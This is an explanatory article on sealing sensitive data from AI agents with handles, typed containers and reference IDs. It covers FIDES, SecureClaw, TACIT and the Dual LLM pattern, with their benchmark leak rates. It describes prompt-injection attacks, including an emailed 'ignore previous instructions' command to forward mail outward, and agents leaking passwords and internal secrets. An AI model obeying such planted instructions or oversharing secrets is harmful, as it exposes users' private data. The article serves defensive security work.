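# Opaque data containers for AI agents: moving sensitive data without reading it

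## Why an agent should carry data it cannot read

An opaque data container is an object that a program can store, copy and pass on without being able to read the data it stands for. Programming-language researchers described such objects in the 1970s, and since about 2023 security researchers have applied the idea to AI agents. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses a tool to call, such as a file search, a database query or an email, receives the result, and repeats this until it has finished the task. An agent that receives a sealed container in place of a password or a medical record can still deliver the container to the right place, while the password or record stays in software that the agent does not control.

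Sealed containers for agents come in three forms. A handle is a name or random identifier for a stored value that the model cannot read. A typed container is a program value whose type lets code transform its contents but not print, return or send them. A placeholder is text that software substitutes for a sensitive string. Trusted software later resolves the container by putting the real value back, usually just before a tool runs. Some systems seal secrets so that the agent cannot leak them. Others seal untrusted text, such as incoming email, so that the agent cannot follow instructions hidden in it. Both use nearly the same mechanisms, but a system built for one purpose may do little for the other.

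### How everything ends up in front of the model

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs ordinary software around the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement in detail. The software passes the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model outputs either a reply for the user or a request, in a fixed format, to call a tool with certain arguments. The software controls whether the call runs. If it runs the call, it appends the result to the conversation, turns the whole conversation into one string, and gives that string to the model for the next step.

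A model's context is the string of text that the software sends it at each step. The model carries nothing else over from the previous step, so a tool result that the software leaves out cannot affect what the model does next. For this reason, the software includes everything by default. If a tool returns a supplier's bank details, the agent sees them, even if nobody decided that it should. The details then remain in the context because the software sends the same text again at every later step.

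### One invoice, handled two ways

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to an approver. In an ordinary agent, the reading tool returns the invoice's full text to the context, including amounts, account numbers, and whatever the supplier typed into the notes field. The model then writes a call to the email tool, with the approver's address and the invoice text as arguments, and the software sends the message.

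SecureClaw does the same job in four steps:

1. **Read.** A gateway, which is trusted software between the tools and the agent, stores the invoice. It gives the agent a reference ID, written here as INV_42 although real IDs are unpredictable strings, and a short summary: vendor A, $4.2k, due Friday.
2. **Plan.** The agent works from the summary and carries the ID through its memory and later tool calls. It has no way to turn the ID back into the invoice.
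3. **Preview.** The agent proposes to send INV_42 to the approver's address. The gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, and a policy engine approves that exact request or refuses it.
4. **Commit.** A separate executor, the only component that can reach the email service, checks that the approval matches the request, is fresh and is unused. Then it swaps the ID for the invoice and sends the message. If anything has changed the recipient since the approval, the executor rejects the request.

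The approver gets the same email whether or not the agent can read the invoice. To forward it, the agent needs to know that the invoice exists and where to send it, but not the account numbers. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent, meaning that one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. But "Forward the invoice if it is under $5,000" requires the agent to learn something about the contents. SecureClaw provides a summary containing the vendor, amount and due date. This summary is a declassification, a deliberate release of some information about a confidential value.

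### Whom the design is meant to stop

Most of this literature starts from the threat of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, to redirect what it does. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of recent project emails, one of which contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this can work because the user's words and the attacker's words end up in one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. He warns against any agent that combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice agent has all three, and its untrusted content is the invoices, which suppliers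 write. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are now developing tools for such attacks.

A container can help here in two ways. If the software seals the supplier's text, the planted instruction never reaches the model. If it seals the secrets instead, the agent may still obey the instruction, but it can leak only INV_42, which is useless to anyone who cannot resolve it.

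The model itself, or the company that runs it, may put sensitive data at risk. Everything in a cloud model's context goes to the provider, however well the agent behaves. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, unique strings whose later use reveals a leak. The test found three provider breaches, stolen prompts, and cases where settings that should have prevented any data retention had no effect. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the cloud model may be cooperating fully with an attacker. The paper's system, TACIT, makes the agent write its actions as small programs, and a compiler rejects any program that would let sealed data out.

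Sealing data can prevent leaks that a model's training does not. Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of secrets, once with the secrets in plain text and once with them sealed. In 120 trials, they paired ordinary tasks with one of ten injected attacks. In another 11, the user's own prompt tried to extract the secrets, either by asking outright or by posing as someone with authority. With plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in none of the 120 trials and 2 of the 11, while MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 3 of the 120 and 8 of the 11. With sealing, neither model leaked anything. Ten prepared attacks are a milder test than an attacker who keeps adapting, so the low injection figures don't show that sealing is unnecessary, even for the better model. The gap between the two models also suggests that how well training protects secrets depends on the model.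 Odersky and colleagues further argue that if a business runs hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, simple mistakes are very likely to open serious security holes.

Agents can also leak data by mistake, without an attacker. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the variables on the machine instead, and leaked live passwords. In *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes agents that left screenshots containing company data publicly accessible. If the variables had held handles instead of passwords, the coding assistant's mistake would have leaked only meaningless identifiers. Screenshots are harder to protect this way, because somebody has to recognise the data as sensitive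 before the agent captures it.

The main systems guard against different parties, which affects what each lets the agent see. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which is in the table below.

| System | Distrusts | Trusts |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, by Costa and colleagues | Data that tools fetch from untrusted sources | The planning model, the user's messages, the tool descriptions |
| TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues | The cloud model, the agent's code, outside content | The compiler, the library of permitted operations, the runtime that executes checked code, an optional local model |
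| SecureClaw, by Ma and Schmid | The whole agent runtime: the model and the software that runs its loop | The gateway, the data store, the policy engine, the executor |

In FIDES, the agent may open a container and read it, but doing so tightens the restrictions on what it can do afterwards. This is reasonable if the model is trustworthy and only the data are suspect. TACIT does not let the agent open containers, because it treats the agent as the adversary, and opening one would reveal the secret to it. Instead, a separate trusted model, which can run locally, reads the contents for the agent and returns a sealed answer.

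### Labels, and how they combine

The restrictions in FIDES come from labels. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trusted. In the simplest version, the confidentiality label is either secret or public, and the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so secret plus public gives secret, and trusted plus untrusted gives untrusted.

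Confidentiality labels can also be sets of readers. Suppose that persons A, B and C may read the invoice, and B, C and D may read a budget. An email that draws on both may go only to people who could have read both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A is allowed to read the invoice, but could learn something about the budget from the email. Integrity works the other way round. If the labels list the people who may have written each document, the combined label is the union, {A, B, C, D}, because any of them could have influenced the result. Both operations are called a join, which gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as each input label.

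Nobody can trace exactly which parts of an agent's context shaped a model's output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined label of everything in the context. Once restricted data enters the context, whatever the model produces afterwards carries the stricter label. This effect is called taint. Before a tool runs, they check that any consequential action comes only from trusted inputs, and that data goes out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

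In an ordinary agent, these rules are safe but very inconvenient. If a user asks the agent to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to a colleague as a chat message, reading the emails makes its context untrusted, and the policy blocks the message. With containers, the emails go into a variable that keeps its own label, and the agent sees only the variable's name. It chooses the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, and the untrusted text appears only in the body of the message, where a policy can allow it. Containers are therefore useful even when the emails hold no secrets and the model is fully trusted, because the agent can still act after fetching untrusted data.

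### Why permissions and sandboxes miss the leak

The more familiar way to restrain a program is to limit what it can reach. Access control allows or denies the use of each data source and each sink, which is a tool that sends data out or changes something in the world, such as one that sends email or makes payments. A sandbox blocks access to files and networks the program doesn't need. Neither tracks data as it moves from one permitted place to another. The invoice agent needs permission to read invoices and send email, and with only those two permissions it can leak an invoice by reading it in one step and emailing it to the wrong person in a later one. A sandbox without email access would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from doing its job. Asking the user to confirm each step is not much better, because people who see many confirmation boxes learn to click yes.

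Checking the final action closely, including the recipient, stops the wrong email, but by then the agent has read the secret and can pass it on by other routes, such as a message to another agent, a note in shared memory or its reply to the user. Ma and Schmid compared several defences, including Faramesh, which authorises actions at the moment of execution. On Agent Security Bench, a set of 2,000 attack cases, Faramesh cut the share of successful attacks from 91.65% to zero. But on 496 attack scenarios from AgentLeak, a benchmark that also looks for leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory, secrets leaked in 93.95% of cases both with Faramesh and without any defence. With SecureClaw, the rates were zero on Agent Security Bench and 3.23% on AgentLeak.

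These runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how current agents would behave. The two identical figures are more informative, because a check on outgoing actions doesn't affect text that moves within the system. Ma and Schmid also switched off SecureClaw's parts one at a time on 24 attacked scenarios. Secrets leaked between agents in five scenarios when reference IDs were off, and in none when the action check was off. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction. Reference IDs don't stop a hijacked agent from proposing a payment to the wrong account, so SecureClaw needs the action check as well.

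### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor of the opaque container is the capability. In the mid-1960s, designers of multi-user computers proposed giving each computation a list of capabilities, each specifying an object it could use and whether it could read, write or execute that object. The program referred to an object by its position in the list, and the supervising software handled the access. But a capability gives its holder access to the object, whereas an agent needs a reference it can hold and pass on without any right to read the contents.

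*Protection in Programming Languages* (Morris, 1973) describes a way to pass data through code that cannot read it. A function called Createseal produces a matched pair of functions, Seal and Unseal. Applying Seal to a value x gives a new object x′, which any part of the program may pass around, but every operation on x′ except the matching Unseal causes an error. Unseal accepts only objects that came from its own Seal. The pair therefore provides limited access, since nobody else can look inside, and authentication, since whoever unseals an object knows where it came from. Morris noticed that a program can have limited access without authentication. If everyone may use Seal and only one party holds Unseal, the contents stay private, but the holder can no longer assume anything about them. The same distinction separates confidentiality from integrity in agents today. Morris wanted protection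 against bugs as well as malice, and wrote that a buggy program might as well be the work of a malicious enemy, even when the same person wrote all the programs involved.

*Confinement of Information in a Dataflow System* (Bic, 1981) used tags called "seals" on values. A sealed value could travel anywhere inside the system but not leave it. The phrase "opaque handle", which Ma and Schmid use for their reference IDs, comes from work on smart homes. *FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) considers an app that unlocks a front door when a camera recognises a face, and needs the Internet to notify the owner. Ordinary permissions would also let it send out the camera images. FlowFence makes the developer split the app. Functions that compute on sensitive data run in sandboxes, and the rest of the code only chains these functions together. That code receives each result as a handle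 that hides the value, its type, size and label, and whether the function failed, so it cannot base a decision on the result. If it passes the handle to another function, FlowFence opens the handle in that function's sandbox and adds the data's labels to the sandbox. Data leaves only through a trusted interface, which checks whether the app's declared policy allows data from that source to go to that sink.

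The added code and delay were modest. The three apps that Fernandes and colleagues converted grew from 232 to 332 lines of code on average, and the door app took 4.9% longer to recognise a face and unlock the door. But the policies were coarse. Mauro Junior, Gama and Prakash (2018) pointed out in *Securing IoT Apps with Fine-grained Control of Information Flows* that a rule that let data reach the network let it reach every server on the network, and they extended FlowFence so that a rule could name the address. A greater obstacle to using this design for agents is that FlowFence's outer code is a finished program, whose author knew which function came next. An agent has to choose the next function as it runs, and the right choice often depends on the data.

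*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) brought the idea to language models, though to keep untrusted text away from the agent rather than to keep secrets from it. The design has a privileged model with tools, a quarantined model without any, and a controller, which is ordinary software. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and assigns it to a variable, $VAR1. The controller fetches the text and keeps it. The privileged model then asks for a summary of $VAR1, the controller gives the real text to the quarantined model, and the summary becomes $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, having seen only the variable names and not the email or the summary. The quarantined model's output can reach the privileged model directly only if the controller can verify it, as with a choice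 from a fixed list of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats its protection, and an attacker can still try to talk the user into copying private data somewhere. Two years later he credited CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, with fixing a flaw in the pattern. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of every step, so that data goes only where it should. FIDES keeps Willison's variables but uses them more sparingly. It hides a result only when showing it would make the label on the agent's context more restrictive.

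## Handles that stand for stored values

The simplest handle is a variable name. Before they describe the full FIDES system, Costa and colleagues set out a stripped-down version, the variable passing planner. A planner is the ordinary software that decides, after every message, whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. This one keeps the conversation so far and a table of variable names with their values. When a tool returns a value, the planner does the following:

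1. It makes up a variable name that it has not used before.
2. It stores the value in the table under that name.
3. It adds the name to the conversation, where an ordinary agent would put the value, and queries the model.
4. If the model asks for another tool call and gives the name as an argument, the planner looks up the name and passes the stored value to the tool.
5. It records the call in the conversation as the model wrote it, with the name and without the value.

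In the last step, the planner records the call with the handle instead of the real value. Otherwise, the value would be in the context at the next step, and hiding it earlier would have been pointless.

Arguments the model writes out itself, such as a recipient, go to the tool unchanged, so the planner has to know which arguments are variable names. Costa and colleagues suggest constrained decoding, in which the software that runs the model allows only certain tokens at each point in the output. This can force the model to mark each argument as a variable or ordinary text and stop it from naming a variable that doesn't exist.

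### Three emails to Slack

In the earlier example, the user wants to send three emails to a colleague as a chat message, in this case on Slack. The model first calls read_emails(number=3). The planner stores the emails and adds the name #read_emails_0 to the conversation. The model then calls send_message, with the colleague as the recipient and #read_emails_0 as the message. The planner replaces the name with the stored emails, and Slack delivers them. The context then contains the user's request, two tool calls and a variable name, but none of the text of the emails.

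If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the colleague receives that instruction along with everything else. The model never reads the instruction, so the instruction cannot change which tool the model calls or where the message goes. But the handle hides the text only from that model, so the instruction could still affect whoever reads the Slack message, including another agent.

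Costa and colleagues build each variable's name from the tool's name, the number of the call, the item's position in a list and the field, so that the model can tell where a hidden value came from. In one example, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner hides every channel name and every message. The agent requests the messages in each channel and gets back lists of variable names, except for one channel, whose list is empty. It then adds Alice to the empty channel, using the variable #get_channels-result-0-3#, without learning the channel's real name.

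FlowFence would not have allowed this, because its handles also hide the size of a value. Visible structure makes an agent more capable, but here it was enough to determine the agent's action. An attacker who could post messages in the quiet channel could have changed the agent's choice without the model reading any of the messages.

The protection did hold up well against planted instructions in tests, though. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, workspace, Slack and travel tasks, and paired each task with every planted instruction available for the same setting. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against the variable-passing planner, even with all policy checks switched off. The full FIDES system let 21 through when its checks were off, because it lets the agent open and read variables. These counts exclude cases that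 AgentDojo scored as successes but Costa and colleagues rejected on inspection, such as injections that only changed the wording of travel advice. The tradeoff was that the planner failed many ordinary tasks.

### Hiding only what would tighten the label

In its simplest form, the variable passing planner hides every tool result, including harmless ones. FIDES looks at the labels first. Let C be the label on the agent's context and ℓ the label on a new piece of data. If FIDES put the data in the context, the context's label would become the join of the two, C ⊔ ℓ. When ℓ is no stricter than C,

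C ⊔ ℓ = C

and the agent can still do everything it could do before. FIDES therefore shows the data. When ℓ is stricter, in confidentiality or in integrity, FIDES stores the data and shows a variable name instead. The context keeps the label C either way.

Tools usually return structured data, and each field can have its own label, so FIDES applies the test piece by piece. It first checks the label on the whole result. If that label is too strict, FIDES replaces the result with a single variable. Otherwise, it checks each item, then each field within it. For example, in a bank transaction where the bank supplies the date and amount and the payer writes the subject line, an agent with a trusted context sees the date, the amount, and a variable name in place of the subject line.

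The visible fields can be enough to finish a task. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o retrieved the recent transactions, judged a large one suspicious, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the model had read only trusted fields. If the software had hidden every field, the agent would have had to open the transactions. The payers' text would then have made its context untrusted, and the policy would have blocked the password change. In another task, the agent found the price of a New Year's gift by picking the only transaction dated 1 January.

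Both answers were partly guesses. The agent never checked the large payment's subject line, which might have explained it. Costa and colleagues treat the gift answer as guesswork and prefer a planner that stops to ask for missing information. Selective hiding gives the agent more information, but the agent may act without realising that some is missing.

Because the test compares new data with the current context, the same value can be hidden in one conversation and visible in another. Once an agent has read a secret, its context is secret too, so FIDES will show it other secrets of the same level in plain text. This rule makes sense if the model is trustworthy, because the policy checks already restrict where the agent can send data, but it is the wrong rule if the concern is the company that hosts the model.

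FIDES can hide both confidential and untrusted fields, but in the experiments Costa and colleagues created variables only for fields that an attacker might have written, and relied on policy checks to protect confidential data. The fall from 152 successful injections to none is therefore evidence that handles keep hostile text away from a model, but it doesn't show how well they protect confidential data.

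Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, this released version also stores each untrusted tool result and gives the model a reference beginning with "var_". Private data gets a label but stays visible to the model. In Microsoft's example, an agent that handles bug reports opens a file of passwords, and the model reads the contents. The framework then blocks the agent from posting a public comment, which keeps the passwords from the public.

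Microsoft also seems to have tightened its default for unlabeled tools. According to the announcement, the framework would treat their results as trusted and public, which left them visible to the model. In Microsoft's current documentation, the default is untrusted and public, so the framework hides the results from the model. This helps against planted instructions but does less to protect secrets, because an unlabeled private file still counts as public when the agent tries to send it somewhere.

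### Names for passwords and keys

Passwords and access keys are the easiest secrets to replace with handles, because an agent needs to use them but rarely needs to know anything about them. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit that does this for agents that write software. The agent writes a command containing the name of a secret. The tool that runs commands finds the name and gives the command the real value as an environment variable, a setting that a running program can read. If the value appears in the command's output, the tool replaces it with a fixed mask before the agent sees the result.

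The mask is necessary because the command has the real secret and could print it. But a mask that looks for the secret's exact text would miss a secret that the command had reversed or encoded. The protection is therefore weaker when the agent can write arbitrary commands than when it can only pass a name to a fixed tool.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) takes the fixed-tool approach. The agent's code names a connector, which is a preconfigured link to an outside service, and a commercial product called Corvic Security Vault adds the key to the request. In testing, the agent's code completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable key, and requests to unrelated addresses received no key. The authors tested one product in their own account, so the result shows that the design can work but not how often such products fail. They also say most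 of the remaining risk lies outside the vault, such as in which actions the agent may take with the connector.

### Reference IDs for an agent that may be hostile

Variable names in FIDES, such as #read_emails_0, are easy to guess. This does little harm because the table of variables belongs to one planner and the planning model is trusted. SecureClaw has to assume that an attacker controls the agent's software and will try to use IDs from other sessions or invent new ones. If its IDs were sequential, like INV_42, the attacker could ask to send INV_43 and INV_44 and see what arrived.

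Ma and Schmid therefore generate reference IDs that nobody can predict. They give this construction:

ID = HMAC-SHA256(k, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash. It turns an input of any length into 256 bits that look random to anyone without the secret key, k. The input is a nonce (a value used only once), a session identifier, and an identifier for the stored object, joined end to end. Every ID has a new nonce, so reading the same invoice twice produces two unrelated IDs.

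An ID of this kind isn't a hash of the secret. A plain hash would be dangerous for short or predictable secrets. An attacker who had the hash of a four-digit PIN could hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. Equal secrets would also have equal hashes, so an agent could tell when two people had the same diagnosis.

The ID does not contain the invoice's text, even in encrypted form, so someone who obtained k could not recover the invoice from it. If the agent handled encrypted invoices instead, anyone who later obtained the decryption key could read every copy left in messages and logs. The executor finds the real value by looking up the ID in the trusted store. If the store deletes the value, every copy of the ID becomes useless.

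The store also keeps restrictions with each value:

| Restriction | Misuse it guards against |
|---|---|
| Caller | A different user presents an ID that they have obtained |
| Session | An agent presents an ID from another conversation |
| Expiry time | Somebody finds an old ID in a log or in memory and tries it |
| Object version | The stored document changes after the agent received the ID |
| Permitted destinations | The agent tries to send the value through a channel where it doesn't belong |

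Unpredictable IDs stop an attacker from reaching values whose IDs the agent never received. Ma and Schmid put a bound on this. If an attacker makes q guesses while N IDs are valid, and each ID has κ random bits, the chance that any guess succeeds is at most

qN / 2^κ

The IDs must have at least 128 bits. With a million valid IDs and a billion guesses, the chance that any guess matches a valid ID is then at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. If the IDs come from a keyed hash, the bound increases by a small term for the chance that someone can distinguish the hash's output from true randomness. The bound also assumes that every failed attempt gets the same generic refusal. If the system answered "expired" to some guesses and "unknown" to others, an attacker would learn which IDs had once existed.

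Session binding protects against the use of copied IDs. Agents are supposed to pass IDs around freely, so the IDs will end up in messages, shared memory and logs. Someone who copies one from a log has a valid ID, however random it is. The session check makes it useless in any other conversation, and the caller check makes it useless to any other user. Neither check stops a hijacked agent from misusing its own ID in its own session, which the approval step is meant to prevent.

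Ma and Schmid tested the approval step with requests that had the wrong session, the wrong caller, or an approval reused from another session, and the executor refused all of them. They did not report a separate test in which an agent tried to resolve a reference ID from someone else's session, so the design is the only evidence for that part of the protection.

### How often agents pass secrets along

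The best evidence that handles keep secrets in place comes from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark that tests for oversharing in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task is to schedule a patient's follow-up appointment and check the insurance with the billing department. The median scenario has 29 sensitive fields, but the task requires only three. Two experts in each domain judged which fields were necessary. Any other field that appears in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer counts as a leak, even if it only passed from one agent to another.

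This strict definition covers a diagnosis that a scheduling agent sends to a billing agent in the same hospital, even if no thief obtains it. El Yagoubi and colleagues include such cases because internal messages are often logged and stored where an attacker or an outside provider may be able to read them, and because privacy laws also limit unnecessary sharing within an organisation.

The tests ran the scenarios on five models, all released in 2024, with one agent coordinating another. Sensitive fields leaked between the agents in 68.8% of runs, and into the final answer in 27.2%. The rate between agents ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. Attacks made little difference to this rate, which was 69.3% without an attack and 66.3% with the strongest kind. Most of these leaks seem to come from agents handing over everything they know when they delegate a task.

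Filtering the final answer doesn't fix this. In a smaller test, a filter cut leaks in the final answer from 48% to 1%, but leaks through internal channels stayed at 31%. Adding filters to the internal channels would help, but they would have to recognise every paraphrase of a secret. In 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues found, the model had rephrased the secret, for example by writing that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. An agent that has received only a reference ID can't paraphrase the stored value because it hasn't seen it.

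Ma and Schmid also ran AgentLeak's 496 attacked scenarios with two defences that work inside the agent's own software. IPIGuard limits how tool calls may depend on each other, and DRIFT enforces rules on the agent's plan and isolates injected instructions. All the runs on these scenarios used GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with a leak.

| System | Final answer | Between agents | Shared memory | Any of these |
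|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.47 | 92.74 | 51.61 | 93.95 |
| IPIGuard | 56.25 | 50.00 | 57.06 | 78.63 |
| DRIFT | 51.21 | 47.98 | 53.63 | 72.18 |
| SecureClaw | 3.02 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 3.23 |

IPIGuard and DRIFT roughly halved the leaks between agents, but secrets appeared in the final answer more often than with no defence. Both defences leave the real data in the context, so the agent can still repeat it. SecureClaw leaked in 16 scenarios, 15 in the final answer and one between agents. In separate tests of tool arguments, tool results and logs, it leaked nothing, while the unprotected agent leaked every time.

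SecureClaw's low overall rate is the effect of the whole system, including the approval step and the short planning summaries the agent gets with each ID. Ma and Schmid's test of 24 attacked scenarios, in which they switched parts off, is better evidence about the handles. Without handles, secrets leaked between agents in five scenarios (20.8%) and through shared memory in two (8.3%). With the approval step off as well, the counts were six and one. In 24 ordinary scenarios with no attack, removing the handles raised the number with leaks from zero to four.

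These numbers are very small. If removing handles made no difference, five changed results would all point the same way by chance about one time in 16, and two would do so half the time. So there is fair evidence that handles make a difference for messages between agents, and almost none for shared memory alone.

The sample also can't show how much of the overall improvement comes from handles. With both parts off, secrets leaked between agents in only a quarter of these scenarios, compared with 92.74% for the unprotected agent in the full test. Ma and Schmid warn against treating these two setups as the same baseline. The 24 scenarios may have been easier, or other parts of SecureClaw may have prevented some leaks.

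There is little evidence from newer models. Ma and Schmid ran 50 AgentLeak scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and found no leaks in any of the three channels. They reported no unprotected run on the same 50 scenarios, so it is unclear in how many the model would have leaked data without protection. They also tested more recent models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, on all 2,000 cases of Agent Security Bench, and no attack succeeded. But that benchmark measures whether an attacker can make an agent take a harmful action, and doesn't track secrets passing between agents.

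The result for internal messages is still likely to hold for other models. A more capable model may be better at hiding a secret in an innocent-looking message, but it can't pass on an invoice that the gateway never gave it. It can pass on anything in the planning summary, and how much of it reaches the final answer will depend on the model.

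## Containers enforced by a programming language

A handle lets an agent move a value but not work on it. An agent that holds #read_emails_0 can send the emails to Slack, but it can't count them or strip out the signatures unless somebody has built a tool for that. With a typed container, the agent can write a small program that works on the contents, and trusted software runs the program without showing the agent the result. However, a program that can read a secret might also print it or send it to a stranger.

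TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), built by Odersky and colleagues, prevents this with a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. The agent acts by sending short Scala 3 programs to a server. If the compiler finds a violation anywhere in a program, none of it runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again. Otherwise, the server runs the program and returns its output. Existing agents such as Claude Code can be used because only the programs they send have to be in Scala.

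### Tracking what a function can do

A capability in TACIT is an ordinary program value that lets code affect or read something outside itself. A file object is one example. Code can write to the file only by calling this object's write method, so the programmer controls access by choosing which code receives the object.

Scala 3 also records capabilities in types. A type describes what kind of value something is, such as text, a number, or a function that turns text into a number. With a feature called capture checking, the type also carries a capture set, which lists the capabilities that the value may use. If out is a file, a function that takes some text and writes it to the file has this type:

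String ->{out} Unit

The function takes a String (text) and returns Unit, a value that carries no information. The capture set {out} shows that the function may use the file. A function that removes spaces from the ends of a text has the type String -> String, with no capture set. Such a function is pure, meaning that it computes a result from its input and has no other effect.

The compiler works out most capture sets from the code, so the agent rarely has to write them. The sets are upper bounds, so a function that writes to out on only some runs still has out in its capture set. The compiler therefore never has to predict which branch a program will take, but it may reject a harmless program. Putting a capability inside another object doesn't hide it. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the current capture checker, gives the example of a logger whose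 capture set contains both the file and the console it writes to.

### Working on a secret without seeing it

When an agent's program reads a file that the administrator has marked as secret, it gets a value of type Classified[String]. The name in brackets is the type of the contents, so a sealed number would be a Classified[Int]. The main operation on such a container is map, which applies a function to the contents and seals the result in a new container. It accepts only pure functions:

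```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val out = access("notes.txt")
  val key = readClassified("secrets/api-key.txt")

  key.map(k => k.trim)        // compiles
  key.map(k => out.write(k))  // the compiler rejects this
}
```

The first function trims the key and uses no capability, so it has the type that map requires. The second writes the key to an ordinary file, which the agent could then read. The second function's capture set is {out}, but map requires an empty one, so the compiler reports that the capability out "cannot flow into capture set {}". Odersky and colleagues collected real cases of this from their tests. One agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside map, and another tried to write sealed security recommendations to a file. Both programs failed to compile.

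The agent can't avoid the rule by opening a file inside the function, because calling requestFileSystem requires a capability for input and output, so no pure function can call it. The agent also can't keep its file access for later. If a program tries to return, from the block above, a function that reads a file when called, the compiler rejects the program, because that function's type would have to mention the file-system capability, which exists only inside the block.

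With a typed container, the content of a result can depend on the secret, but the agent's choice of action can't. A pure function could, for example, choose between two wordings of a letter according to the patient's diagnosis, and the letter would stay sealed. In the earlier invoice task, the agent must forward an invoice only if it is under $5,000. It can compute whether the amount is under the limit, but the answer is a Classified[Boolean], a sealed true or false. Ordinary code can't branch on a sealed value, so the agent can't use the answer to decide whether to send the email.

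In the paper's design, a container has two more operations, aggregate and reveal. Aggregate combines two containers into one that holds a pair, which is useful for comparing two contracts. Reveal returns the contents in plain form, but only to code that holds a capability called CanAccess. A user with the right clearance could have this capability, but the agent never does. The library in the paper's appendix has neither operation, but it has flatMap, a version of map for functions that themselves return a sealed value, which can be used in place of aggregate. The library has no replacement for reveal, so an agent's program has no method for opening a container, and the user sees the contents in another way.

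### The trusted model and the two output channels

TACIT has a call named chat for tasks that no short function can do, such as summarising a contract. It takes a prompt and a Classified[String], sends both to the trusted model, and returns the reply as another Classified[String]. The agent can write the summary to a protected file or pass it to another sealed operation, but can't read it.

The trusted model resembles Willison's quarantined model, which also reads text on the agent's behalf, but its main purpose is to keep secrets from the company that hosts the agent. It also gives some protection against injected instructions. If a contract contains an instruction to email the company's files to a stranger, the trusted model may try to follow it, but it has no tools, and its reply never reaches the agent. The instruction could still distort the summary and mislead the user.

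The compiler treats chat as a pure function, even though chat sends the secret to another service. That is safe only if the service keeps nothing and passes nothing on, which the compiler can't check. According to the project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT* page on GitHub, the administrator sets up the second model by entering a web address, and any service with an OpenAI-compatible interface will work. If the administrator enters a cloud provider's address, any secret passed to chat goes to that provider, and every program still compiles as before.

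Another limitation is that the agent writes the function for map before anyone has looked at the contents. If the agent expects dates in one format and the contract uses another, the function may fail, and the agent can't look at the contract to find out why. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, lets the trusted local model write code while the program runs. The agent's function contains a request to this model, which sees the contents and writes a suitable program. The compiler then checks that program under the same rule, with no capabilities available. The processing can therefore adapt to the document while the result stays sealed.

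TACIT has two output channels for showing results to the user. The normal channel goes to the agent, and from there into the cloud model's context. The secure channel goes only to the user. When a program prints ordinary data, both channels carry the same text. When it prints a sealed value, the secure channel carries the real contents and the normal channel carries the string "Classified(****)". Any attempt to turn a container into text gives the same redacted string.

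Odersky and colleagues show how this works over two turns of a conversation:

1. The user asks for a summary of a protected contract. The agent's program opens the folder, reads the contract into a container, passes it to chat, and stores the sealed reply under the name summary.
2. The program prints summary. The user reads the actual summary, and the agent gets "Classified(****)".
3. The user asks a follow-up question about the summary's length. The agent writes a program that uses map to count the characters in summary, and prints the result.
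4. The user sees the number, and the agent again gets "Classified(****)".

The container persists between turns because it is only a value, but the permission to read the folder ends with the block that requested it. The agent wrote the code that computed the summary's length, but it doesn't learn the result unless the user reveals it, for example by asking the agent to cut the 900-word summary in half.

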